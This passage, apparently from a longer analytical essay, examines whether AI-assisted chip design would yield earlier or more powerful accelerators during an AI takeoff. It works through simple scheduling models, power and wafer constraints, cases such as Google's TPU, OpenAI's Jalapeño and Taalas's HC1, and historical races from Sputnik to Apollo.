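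Now suppose the company needs a performance of 15 as soon as possible, and extra performance is worth nothing. Design takes (15 − 6)/k months, so the new tools cut it from 9 months to 3. This is the clearest case for earlier chips, but it depends on the threshold staying fixed. If rivals' progress raised it from 15 to 33, design would take 9 months again, even with the new tools.

A company might instead lose some value for every month it waits. Let the value of any given performance fall at a rate r per month. The company then maximizes

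(6 + kt) × exp(−r(t + L))

and its best design time is t = 1/r − 6/k. Fixed latency reduces the value of the chip but has no effect on the best design time. With r = 1/15, the value halves about every ten months. The old tools again lead to 9 months of design and a performance of 15. The new ones lead to 13 months and a performance of 45.

If r also rises to 1/6, so that the value halves about every four months, the company designs for 4 months and launches a chip with a performance of 18. The chip is slightly better than the original and takes less than half as long to design. The urgency shortened the schedule, not the faster tools. With r = 1/6 and the old tools, the best design time would have been zero, and the company would have shipped its reused blocks at once, so the new tools actually lengthened the schedule by making four months of design worthwhile.

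The best performance at launch in this example is always k/r. If productivity triples, the company will build the same chip as before and take the whole gain as time only if urgency also triples. If urgency rises by less than that, the chip will be better than before, and design will take less than the original nine months only if r goes above 1/11, an increase of just over a third. The model can't be used to determine whether a takeoff would raise r that much.

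The last possibility is that performance has a ceiling. If the manufacturing process and the memory are already fixed, for example, more design work may only bring the chip closer to what they allow. Refinements like the area savings on OpenAI's Jalapeño are useful, but a team can't repeat them forever. Let performance be 1 − exp(−kt), so that 1 is the ceiling, there are no reused blocks, and k is the rate at which design work closes the gap. With value again falling at rate r, the best design time is

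t = (1/k) × ln(1 + k/r)

which always falls as k rises. With r = 1/15, an increase in k from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts design from about 9.2 months to 5.7, while performance rises from 60% of the ceiling to 82%. The company gets a better chip earlier without any increase in urgency.

| What the company wants | Design time and performance with the old tools | With tools three times as productive |
|---|---|---|
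| Most use before a fixed date | 9 months, 15 | 11 months, 39 |
| A performance of 15 as soon as possible | 9 months, 15 | 3 months, 15 |
| Most value, with slow decay (r = 1/15) | 9 months, 15 | 13 months, 45 |
| Most value, with fast decay (r = 1/6) | 0 months, 6 | 4 months, 18 |
| Most value, with slow decay and a performance ceiling | 9.2 months, 60% of ceiling | 5.7 months, 82% of ceiling |

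Better tools shorten design in only two of these five rows, the one with a threshold and the one with a ceiling. In both, extra performance eventually becomes worthless or very hard to get. Urgency shortens design with either set of tools. When performance keeps its value and is easy to add, better tools alone make the project longer. Anyone who predicts that AI design tools will bring chips out sooner therefore has to argue for urgency, a threshold or a ceiling, not just faster tools.

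Even the ceiling doesn't guarantee an earlier chip if the company starts with a lot of reused design. If reuse already provides half the ceiling, the old tools lead to 2.2 months of design and the new ones to 3.4. Further gains begin to shorten the project only when k rises beyond about 0.2. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern between their two bounds, where a modest improvement in a slow team lengthens the project and a large one shortens it. Small yearly gains in productivity could therefore have had the opposite effect on schedules from a sudden large one.

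The illustration is simplified. It covers one chip that works the first time, whereas companies design a series of chips and some need re-spins. The team stays the same size, and the new tools speed up all of its work equally, although in practice they might barely speed up verification. The company can launch on any day it likes, and its rivals don't respond. The company also knows k in advance, whereas a real team learns how productive its new tools are only during the project, after it has promised a performance target to its customers and a tape-out date to the foundry.

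## What a takeoff would reward: an earlier chip or more computing

In the decay-rate model, a company shortens its design schedule when a chip's value falls quickly. An AI takeoff might make that value fall very quickly. But a takeoff might also leave developers so short of electricity and factory capacity that they would rather wait for a better chip. And a takeoff driven by software might be over before either the earlier chip or the better one was ready.

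### What a delay would cost

The case for speed is that AI progress compounds. A developer with slightly better AI systems can use them as researchers to widen its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building their successors. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found some support for this when it reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credit much of the increase to AI itself. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may be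 slower.

Rivals are also close together. According to Amodei, only a few months usually separate the American developers, and their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If that is right, imitation removes about half the American lead, which makes coming first less valuable, as in Reinganum's model. But Forethought argues that a large enough software explosion could carry one company very far ahead, so even a three-month lead at the start might be decisive.

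One can put a rough price on a delay using effective compute, which multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so it doubles every three to four months. Suppose a given amount of computing loses value as fast as the frontier advances. A later chip then has to be better by the amount the frontier has moved while the developer waited:

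| Growth at the frontier | Performance needed if 6 weeks later | If 3 months later | If 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Tenfold a year | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100-fold a year | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

The tenfold row is the recent rate, and the 100-fold row is a takeoff twice as fast, with tenfold growth every six months. Tenfold growth probably overstates how fast a chip becomes outdated, because better software usually runs on old chips too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the software efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, or fourfold a year. Dividing tenfold by fourfold leaves 2.5-fold a year for the computing itself. This figure is rough because the two estimates come from different data.

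The table implies that small refinements justify only short waits. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that the second stepping of OpenAI's accelerator has roughly 25% better performance per watt than the first. That gain would be worth a wait of about three months if the frontier grew 2.5-fold a year, five weeks at tenfold, and less than three weeks at 100-fold. A revised chip has to go back through the factory, so a developer in a takeoff would have good reason to deploy the first version if it worked.

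However, a new chip is usually only part of a developer's computing. If it replaces a fifth of the fleet and is twice as fast as the chips it replaces, total computing rises by 20%, or about a month of progress at tenfold a year. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability multiplies the computing needed, so a developer can give up a large share of its computing and fall behind less than one might expect. By the same reasoning, a late or weak chip would rarely delay a developer by more than a month or two, unless most of its fleet depended on it. That delay matters only if the race is close enough for a month or two to decide it.

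### Designing for models that keep changing

A chip can also become outdated because AI models change while engineers are designing it. Shan and colleagues describe three eras of language models, which mainly recalled knowledge, then reasoned at length, and then worked as agents. Each shift changed the mix of work that chips had to do. For example, an agent rereads a long history of its own actions, unlike a model that answers one question.

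This is an argument for short projects, because designers can make their guesses closer to when the chip goes into use. OpenAI responded by making its chip more general. Language models process a prompt in one phase and generate the answer in another, and the two phases strain hardware in different ways. A developer can buy separate chips for each phase, which is efficient as long as the mix of work stays constant. OpenAI chose to run both phases on the same chips, giving up some theoretical efficiency so that no chip would sit idle when the mix changed. It also built a network that can join up to 2,048 of the chips, which leaves room for much larger models. Shan and colleagues put that network at only about 10% of the system's cost.

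A general chip stays useful for longer, so its owner has less reason to hurry. Designers might therefore use some of a productivity gain to make chips more flexible, a form of absorption that would not show up in headline performance figures. But a team that could finish a chip in a few months might instead specialize it for current models and plan to replace it when the models changed.

### When electricity, wafers or memory is the limit

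According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI designs for performance per watt because the supply of data-center power limits it more than money or floor space does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly tells customers that throughput per watt determines their revenue when their power is fixed at a gigawatt. Huang has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is sound. At a site that can draw 100 megawatts, a chip with 25% better performance per watt adds as much computing as another 25 megawatts would.

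Those megawatts are hard to get quickly. Shan and colleagues explain that a site's capacity depends on its grid connection, cooling and backup generation, and that waiting for the grid often takes longer than getting the hardware and constructing the building. Some developers install gas turbines on site to avoid the wait. If a new site gets its power in September, accelerators that arrive in March will sit idle until then unless the developer uses them to replace older ones at another site.

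Wafers and memory might also run short, and each shortage would favor a different design. The second stepping of Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second on a die as large as the reticle limit allows. A die of similar size in Nvidia's Rubin, made on the same process, can do 17.5 quadrillion, about 30% more. But Rubin draws 900 to 1,150 watts per compute die against Jalapeño's 700, and only its more efficient configuration does about as well as Jalapeño per watt. On these peak figures, a developer short of wafers would prefer Rubin, while one short of power would do at least as well with Jalapeño. If memory were the bottleneck, the best design would be the one that got the most work out of each memory stack. Shan and colleagues say this was one of Jalapeño's main design principles.

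A shortage can favor the earlier chip, because developers can't save up power or factory time. Each month a site runs inefficient chips, it loses the extra computing that better chips would have done with the same power. Suppose a developer has a fixed supply of power, and its existing chip gives it one unit of computing a month. It could have a new chip now that gives 1.5 units a month, or run the existing chip for six more months and then get one that gives 2. After a year, the total is 18 units either way. After two years, the early chip has delivered 36 units, while waiting has delivered 42. The developer should take the early chip only if it expects the race to be decided within a year.

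If the developer had no existing chip to run while it waited, the two plans would not be even until the end of the second year. As in Cohen and colleagues' model, a developer loses much less by waiting if it already has good chips or can buy them from Nvidia.

A developer might buy the early chip and later replace it with the better one. That would mean buying two sets of hardware and moving its software twice, which is hard to justify for a small improvement, as Ho's remark about a 2% gain suggests. But Nvidia's latest rack system delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of one built on its previous generation of chips, according to company performance claims that Shan and colleagues analyzed. A developer short of power would probably replace its fleet for a gain that large.

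Developers can also get more computing without a new design. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software quality, computing per dollar and dollars spent. Developers can raise spending quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to that run. For a developer with money and spare power, ordering more of an existing chip is often the fastest way to add computing, because the chip is already in production, its faults are known and its software works. Once the factories are full or the power runs out, only a better chip or better software will help.

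### Time lags in the three feedback loops

Whether a new chip matters in a takeoff depends on how long it takes to affect AI progress, compared with other ways of speeding it up. Forethought gives rough time lags for its three feedback loops:

| Loop | Main causes of the lag | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new leading model | About 3 months |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories, then making a stock of new chips | Many months |
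| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |

Some parts of each loop are faster than others. Developers can improve a model after its main training in much less than three months. In the chip technology loop, a factory can often start making a new design right away, but a better lithography machine must first be built and installed. In the order Forethought expects, gains from chip design would therefore come after the quickest software gains and before any that require refitting a factory.

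Forethought also expects AI to automate chip work later than software work. AI companies can generate their own data on software research and know their own workflows. Chip work is more varied, much of the knowledge behind it passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and hardware researchers need physical experiments to test ideas. This argument is weaker for chip design than for the rest of chip technology, because designers can test much of their work in simulation.

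Davidson's model of a takeoff includes a one-year delay before progress in hardware research takes effect. He describes this as an average over improvements that need new factories and improvements that don't. A new accelerator design for an existing manufacturing process doesn't need a new factory, so one year may be too long for it. But the model has no further delay for volume production, and Davidson says a new chip would still take months or years after the first year to make up a significant part of the world's computing. He also agrees that new factories could take longer than he assumed if the suppliers of their machines had to expand first, and that longer delays would make software relatively more important.

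The schedule for Jalapeño suggests that volume production can matter more than the initial delay. OpenAI taped out the chip in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect production to increase gradually over 2027, with most of the output towards the end of that year, about two years after tape-out. Even if the design had taken no time, a one-year takeoff that began at tape-out would have ended before the chip contributed much.

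### Would the takeoff be over first?

Forethought thinks that AI systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months on existing hardware. If so, a chip whose design began at the start of the takeoff would come too late, and it would hardly matter whether its designers had aimed for an earlier chip or a more powerful one.

How likely this is depends on how much automation speeds up software research. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, puts the initial speed-up at two to 20 times the earlier pace, based on estimates it calls very speculative. If software efficiency now doubles every six months, doubling the pace would produce a 16-fold gain in a year. At 20 times the pace, efficiency would double 40 times in a year, a gain of about a trillion-fold. That is roughly all the improvement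 Forethought thinks is possible before software reaches physical limits.

Chip experts cited by Forethought guessed that an AI designer thinking 100 times as fast as a human might multiply computing per dollar by 1.5 to four over a year, and that a perfect processor design might multiply it by ten to 100 or more. A fourfold gain would be a valuable addition to a 16-fold gain in software but would make almost no difference next to a trillionfold one. These guesses are also for computing per dollar, which is less useful to a developer limited mainly by power.

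One objection is that software research needs chips too, because a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once. Forethought sees this as one of two main obstacles to a software explosion, along with the time it takes to train each new model. It thinks developers could probably get around both, since better algorithms also let experiments and training use less computing. But if they can't, software progress will slow down, and new chips will have time to arrive when developers need them most. So the choice between speed and performance is most likely to matter in takeoffs where computing is the bottleneck.

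The value of an earlier chip depends on how long the takeoff lasts. In Davidson's simulations, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, measured from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. The chip project in the earlier example takes 36 months, or 20 months with faster design. If it started on the first day of the median takeoff, the slower version would finish just as the takeoff ended, while the faster one would leave 15 months to use the chip. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs last less than ten months, so neither chip would arrive in time. Another tenth last more than 12 years, long enough for several generations of chips, so getting the first one early would matter much less.

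The simulations date from 2023 and depend on very uncertain inputs. Davidson's best guesses for the length of takeoff, which allow for things the model leaves out, run from under four months at the tenth percentile to 20 years at the ninetieth. Still, the example shows that faster design makes the most difference in takeoffs of about two or three years. In a much shorter takeoff, only chips that developers had already ordered would matter.

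An early chip could also be valuable in Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, where software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further progress has to come from chips and factories. A developer that had a new accelerator ready when software stalled could move ahead of its rivals. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold over some months, and the resulting AI systems find ways to make chips much faster. Design schedules set before the takeoff would then be largely irrelevant.

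Even if software alone drives a takeoff, the choice of chip could matter beforehand. Forethought expects the developer with the most AI chips and the best algorithms to be able to run the fastest software explosion. A developer that believes this will want as much computing as possible before the takeoff starts. Nobody knows when that will be, so every month of delay carries some risk of missing it. This is a good argument for speed, but buying existing chips may work better than hurrying a new design. A developer that expected a takeoff within a year could not finish a 20-month chip project in time, but it could try to buy more accelerators already in production.

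### Calls to slow the race

Race pressure could also fall if developers agree to slow down or governments make them. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

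Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he proposes a law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI systems may improve their successors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future ones. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

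Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are so close together. At tenfold growth a year, the frontier advances by about 30% in six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing, so the company is giving up less than that 30%.

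Critics doubt that this will slow the race much. Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly short. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies are giving evaluators some access, but not the full access they promised. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei gives no specific capability thresholds and presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. As of early December 2026, the broader limits are still proposals. The Business Times thinks a safety law has become more likely since the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections.

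A binding waiting period could change the choice facing chip designers. If training a model takes three months, a wait of 60 to 90 days before it can help build its successor would stretch the cycle to five or six months. Progress would slow by less than that, because older models could keep working on research in the meantime. But a slower software loop would still give new chips more time to arrive and reduce the penalty for waiting for a better one.

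Competition with China might limit this effect, since American developers would feel more pressure if Chinese ones kept going at full speed. ChinaTalk argues that the danger from Chinese competition is smaller than many people think, and that restrictions on American developers' computing or research methods would shrink their lead but probably not erase it. If American companies only held back finished models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and might not get any closer. A company that starts designing an accelerator now must set its schedule before it knows whether any of these limits will become law.

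## What designs made for speed give up

A developer that wants a chip early can wait for better design tools, or it can ask its engineers to design less. The engineers might repeat one block many times, use circuits and manufacturing methods they already know, or leave features out. Nearly all of these shortcuts reduce the chip's performance, flexibility or useful life.

Better tools also make the shortcuts less worthwhile. Suppose a feature takes three months to design and verify with the old tools. Dropping it saves three months, but with tools three times as productive it saves only one. A developer no more rushed than before will then be more inclined to keep the feature, which is another way designs absorb the gains from better tools.

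The designers of Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator for running trained AI models, published an account of what they gave up to meet a short schedule. In 2013, Google projected that it would have to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It wanted a chip with ten times the cost-performance of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the more general kind of accelerator that Nvidia sells. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team, which included OpenAI's Richard Ho, designed, verified, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

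### Repeating one block

The TPU's main component is a 256 by 256 grid of identical units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers can write and verify the RTL for one unit and then copy it 65,536 times. The layout also repeats, which shortens physical design too. Control logic, which is much harder to design in an ordinary processor or GPU, takes up only 2% of the TPU's die.

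Many of the copies sit idle. Across the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues measured, the TPU averaged 21 trillion of a possible 92 trillion operations a second. It was still about 15 times as fast as the GPU Google was using, because the units were so small and used so little power that wasting most of their capacity didn't matter much.

Adding more copies doesn't always help. One application used a 600 by 600 matrix. The TPU's grid covers it in nine steps that take 18 microseconds in total. A 512 by 512 grid would need only four steps, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Much of the larger grid would be working on empty space at the edges of the matrix.

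A design like this is compact, because it has few distinct parts to create and verify, but it need not be small. Here is a made-up comparison, using the same units of design as the earlier example and a team of 150 engineers who each complete one unit a month:

| | Large chip of repeated tiles | Small irregular chip |
|---|---|---|
| Parts to design | One tile (900 units) and shared logic (600 units) | 12 different blocks (200 units each) |
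| Design time | 10 months | 16 months |
| Die area | 800 mm² | 200 mm² |
| Dies without a defect | 45% | 82% |

The large chip is ready for tape-out six months earlier, although it has four times the area. The real lead would probably be shorter, because engineers also have to deliver power across the larger die, remove its heat and check the whole layout.

The small chip has a higher yield. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is exp(−area × defects per unit area), and the table assumes one defect per 1,000 mm². The large chip can make up part of the difference if it consists mostly of repeated tiles. Suppose it has 64 tiles, which cover 90% of its area, and needs only 60 of them to work. The manufacturer can then switch off up to four faulty tiles, which makes about 92% of the dies usable. Buyers lose a little performance because they get 60 tiles instead of 64.

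Repetition can speed up deployment too. Google couldn't use a supercomputer built from its third generation of TPUs until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips, so one late component delayed the whole machine. In the next generation, optical switches made each rack independent, so Google could use each block of 64 chips as soon as it was ready (*TPU v4*, 2023).

### Familiar circuits, processes and packages

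Reusing existing circuits removes work from the RTL and verification stages, and reusing the surrounding system removes work from bring-up. Google put the TPU on a card that plugged into its existing servers, to reduce the risk of delay. The server's processor also sent the TPU its instructions, so the team didn't have to design and debug circuits for fetching them. As a result, the TPU depended on a fairly slow connection to the server. Communication with the server took 11% to 76% as long as the TPU's own computation, depending on the application.

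The team probably gave up the most performance by using a simpler memory interface. Jouppi and colleagues modeled a TPU that they might have designed on the same manufacturing process if they had had more than 15 months. A new interface for the faster type of memory used on GPUs would have made the chip 2.6 or 3.9 times as fast, depending on how one averages the applications, or 1.9 or 3.2 times as fast after allowing for communication with the server. They also considered raising the clock rate by 50%, but this would have made almost no difference without the faster memory, because four of the six applications spent their time waiting for data.

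Whether Google should have waited for the new interface depends partly on how fast computing loses value. If its value falls 2.5-fold a year, a chip 1.9 times as fast is worth a wait of about eight months. If it falls 100-fold a year, the same chip is worth a wait of less than two months. So if the new interface would have taken six months, for example, waiting would have been the better choice at the slower rate but not at the faster one. This calculation leaves out two other reasons for Google to hurry: it expected a shortage of computing, and it had no earlier TPU to fall back on.

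A mature manufacturing process mainly shortens physical design. The layout rules have settled, other customers have already tested the standard cells, and engineers know what tends to go wrong, so the first version is less likely to need a re-spin. The designers also don't have to wait for the foundry to get a new process working. But each operation takes more area and power than on a newer process.

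Google made the TPU on a 28-nanometre process, which was mature but not outdated. The Nvidia GPU it competed with also used 28 nanometres, though Apple was already selling phones with 20-nanometre chips in 2014. A later 16-nanometre Nvidia GPU could do 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second at 250 watts, while the TPU could do 92 trillion at no more than 75 watts. These are peak figures, but they suggest that a specialized chip on an older process can beat a general one on a newer process. A rival that made a specialized chip on the newer process would have both advantages.

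Avoiding new packaging methods, as the Jalapeño team avoided 3D stacking, shortens physical design and bring-up, because engineers don't have to model heat flowing between stacked dies or work out which die in a stack is faulty. But a chip with no advanced packaging can have only one die, and it can't sit close enough to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to use them. Most accelerators that run large language models would lose far too much this way, so their designers can realistically avoid only the newest packaging methods.

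### Leaving features out

Dropping a feature saves more than the work of verifying it alone, because engineers may also have to test it together with each of the other features. Ten optional features form 45 pairs and seven form 21, so removing three of the ten removes more than half of the pairs.

The TPU team left out circuits for skipping multiplications by zero and gave its deployment schedule as the reason. Jouppi and colleagues cite a later research design that skipped them and ran 1.4 times as fast on average, since 44% of the inputs to its multiplications were zeros. The team also lacked time for many energy-saving features. At 10% of its full workload, the TPU used 88% of its full power, compared with 56% for the Intel processor. The missing energy-saving features would matter to a developer short of electricity, unless it could keep its chips busy all the time.

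The TPU was better for leaving out some features of ordinary processors, such as caches and circuits that guess which instruction will come next. These features raise average speed but make the time for any single task less predictable. One Google application had to answer 99% of requests within about seven milliseconds. Under that limit, the GPU could use only 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU could use 80%.

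Leaving out other features made more work for software engineers. Later TPUs, for example, can't reorder instructions while a program is running. According to *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (2020), the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, has to schedule them in advance. This is often a good trade in a race, because engineers can keep improving a compiler after tape-out, when it is too late to change the circuits.

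Better software freed up memory on the first TPU after it was deployed. Its designers gave it 24 megabytes of working memory, partly so that they could write a simpler compiler in the time available. For the first 18 months of deployment, the software needed all of it. A better memory allocator then reduced the need to 14 megabytes, which left room for larger models. However, moving work from hardware to software doesn't shorten time-to-capability if the first version of the software is too poor to use.

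### A chip for one AI model

Designers can also narrow the chip's task, which shortens every stage from architecture to verification because there are fewer kinds of work to plan for and test. The TPU could run trained models but not train them, and Google bought GPUs for training. Running models needs less numerical precision than training, so the TPU could use 8-bit whole numbers. Multiplying these takes about a sixth of the area and energy of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, so narrowing the task also made the chip faster. The team still kept it general enough to run several types of neural network, including ones that Google hadn't needed in 2013.

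Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a single AI model into the circuits of a chip, including the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Ordinary accelerators spend much of their time and energy fetching weights from memory. Taalas's first chip, the HC1, has them permanently in place, so it needs no high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, and Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), Taalas claims this is 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200 GPU at a tenth of the power.

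The HC1 has a compact design but is a large chip. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) gives its area as 815 mm², close to the reticle limit, with 53 billion transistors. A company of about 25 people produced it for $30 million. They designed everything from scratch and laid out much of it by hand. This was feasible because the design had so few distinct parts.

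Taalas needs to change only two of the chip's more than 100 layers to build in a different model. Its chief executive, Bajic, claims in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company can turn a model it has never seen before into hardware in two months. The Next Platform takes this to mean two months from receiving the weights to having working cards, while SiliconANGLE gives two months as the time to tape-out, which comes before manufacturing. Since making a wafer from the start takes months, producing working cards in two months presumably requires the foundry to prepare wafers in advance and add the two custom layers at the end.

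On either reading, the two months cover only the work done after the basic chip exists, and developing that chip took about two and a half years. After that, hardly any design work remains for better tools to speed up.

To fit the model on the first version of its chip, Taalas stored the weights in only three or six bits each. Bajic admits that this makes the model perform somewhat worse, and *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who helped the company evaluate the chip, says the loss of quality is clear. The speed comparison with GPUs is therefore not quite like for like, and Taalas ran the HC1 tests itself. The next generation will use a standard 4-bit format.

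Larger models would also have to be split across many chips. The next generation should hold about 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with 671 billion, such as DeepSeek R1, would need 34 chips. Each would hold different weights and presumably need its own version of the two custom layers. Spare tiles may not work well either, because no two parts of the chip do quite the same job.

The greatest risk is that the model becomes outdated. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024 and was 19 months old when Taalas presented the HC1. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, infers that Taalas needs a long time to put a new model into silicon. This doesn't quite follow, since Taalas may have picked the model long before finishing its basic design, and Bajic says the company chose Llama because the model was small and openly available.

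Taalas has not yet publicly shown that it can deliver a new model in two months. A second model would be better evidence. Bajic expected one in the laboratory in spring 2026, but reports from that August and November on AMD's purchase of the company describe only the Llama chip as running. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* called the HC1 a technology demonstrator at its launch, and Tech.eu's *AMD acquires AI chip startup Taalas for $2.9B* (2026) still called it a demonstrator nine months later.

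If software efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Forethought estimates, better models cancel out a tenfold hardware advantage in about 20 months. By that rough measure, Llama's age had already cancelled out most of the HC1's advantage before anyone could try the chip. The problem would be worse in a takeoff. If a developer replaced its leading model every three months, a chip that took two months to make would run the leading model for only one month, while a general accelerator could load each new model.

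The Next Platform argues that major releases are getting further apart and that users become attached to old models. A takeoff would probably bring releases closer together. Still, an old model can be good enough for routine work, and the HC1 accepts small sets of extra weights that adapt it to particular tasks. The commentary *Hardwired* compares the HC1 with a chip from Cerebras that fills a whole wafer and can run any model that fits. By Taalas's figures, the Cerebras chip is about nine times slower than the HC1 on the same Llama model.

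AMD apparently intends to use both approaches, because it plans to run Taalas chips next to its own GPUs. The GPUs could handle new models at once, while the hard-wired chips take over those that stay in heavy use. AMD is taking the idea seriously, but it has committed only about half of the $2.9 billion price outright. Up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

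### What earlier races gave up

Governments have faced the same choice in earlier technological races. In 1956, Soviet engineers began work on Object D, a scientific satellite that would weigh more than a tonne. Its instruments fell behind schedule, and the rocket's engines were weaker than planned. Sergei Korolev, who led the program, feared that the Americans would launch first, so he proposed a much simpler satellite. Sputnik 1 weighed 84 kilograms and carried little more than radio transmitters and batteries. It reached orbit in October 1957 and transmitted for three weeks.

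The Soviet Union launched Object D as Sputnik 3 in May 1958, after the United States had put Explorer 1 into orbit in January and Vanguard 1 in March. Explorer was partly a response to Sputnik, but the Americans had planned Vanguard years earlier. If the Soviet Union had waited for the better satellite, it would probably have come second. Any object in orbit was enough to win, so the instruments Korolev left out had no value in that race. He could also use an existing missile as the rocket.

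The US Navy made a similar choice with Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, though here performance still mattered. The Navy wanted a range of 1,500 nautical miles but accepted 1,200 for the first version so it could deploy the missile years earlier than originally planned. To save more time, shipbuilders cut open an attack submarine already under construction and inserted a section for 16 missiles. The submarine went on patrol in November 1960. The shorter range meant submarines had to come closer to their targets and had less sea to hide in.

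The Navy soon recovered the lost performance. A missile with the full 1,500-mile range entered service in 1962, and one with a 2,500-mile range followed in 1964. The Navy also refitted the early submarines with the longest-range missile, so the submarines, the most expensive part of the system, outlasted the hurried first missile. An AI developer could similarly keep its data center if the racks, cooling and network could take the next chip. An early accelerator with modest performance would then cost the developer much less than if every new chip needed a new data center.

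During the Second World War, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them, so the United States raced to build large numbers of cargo ships called Liberty ships. Modern steam turbines would have made these ships faster, but the Navy needed most of the factories that could make turbines. The Liberty ships used an older type of piston steam engine that many more companies could build, and sailed at about 11 knots. American shipyards built more than 2,700 of them and cut the average construction time from about eight months to about six weeks.

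The slower engine was less of a drawback because many of the ships sailed in convoys, which could go no faster than their slowest member. The haste also led to cracks in the hulls of some ships, especially in cold water, and a few broke in two. The faster Victory ships, most of them with turbines, began to join the fleet in 1944.

Whether Liberty ships are a good precedent for building large numbers of simple accelerators depends on what is scarce. The ships' old engine worked well because it avoided the scarce component. A plain chip on an older process could similarly avoid a shortage of HBM or advanced packaging. But if electricity is scarce, a large number of inefficient chips would make the shortage worse.

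Apollo's engineers simplified a good deal, even though the race to the Moon produced some of the most ambitious engineering of the century. In 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. The engineering was ambitious because that target was very hard to reach, not because the deadline made the engineers want the best spacecraft they could imagine.

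In the Apollo program, for example, NASA sent a small landing craft down from lunar orbit, which avoided the need for a rocket even larger than the Saturn V. The guidance computer used almost nothing but copies of one simple logic circuit, much as the TPU repeats its multipliers. The first landing, in 1969, carried a reduced set of experiments, and the full set flew on the next mission. NASA also used more people to save time, around 400,000 at the peak. Haste probably contributed to the fire that killed three astronauts in 1967, after which no crew flew for more than 20 months.

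A distant target also suited the United States, which was behind in the space race. In 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised the White House that the country had an excellent chance of winning a race to the Moon, because the Soviet Union would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as the ones it had. The Soviet lead would therefore count for less. An AI developer with a weak current chip might likewise do better to aim for a big improvement than to rush out a chip slightly worse than its rivals' chips.

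Sputnik and Apollo were both races to a threshold, and the height of the threshold explains most of the difference between them. In such races, designers keep whatever they need to reach the threshold and can drop the rest. In a race for quantity, they can accept a worse product if it uses less of whatever limits production. In a race for performance, there is no level at which they can stop. Polaris came closest to this kind of race, and the Navy managed it by fielding a weaker missile first and replacing it twice within four years. Chips can be fielded and replaced that quickly only if the factories can keep up.

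These four cases are well known mostly because they succeeded, so they probably make both simplification and ambition look safer than they are. The N1, the Soviet Moon rocket from the same race as Apollo, is a counterexample. Its builders saved time and money by never test-firing the complete first stage on the ground, and all four of its launches failed.

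## What AI-assisted chip projects did with the gain

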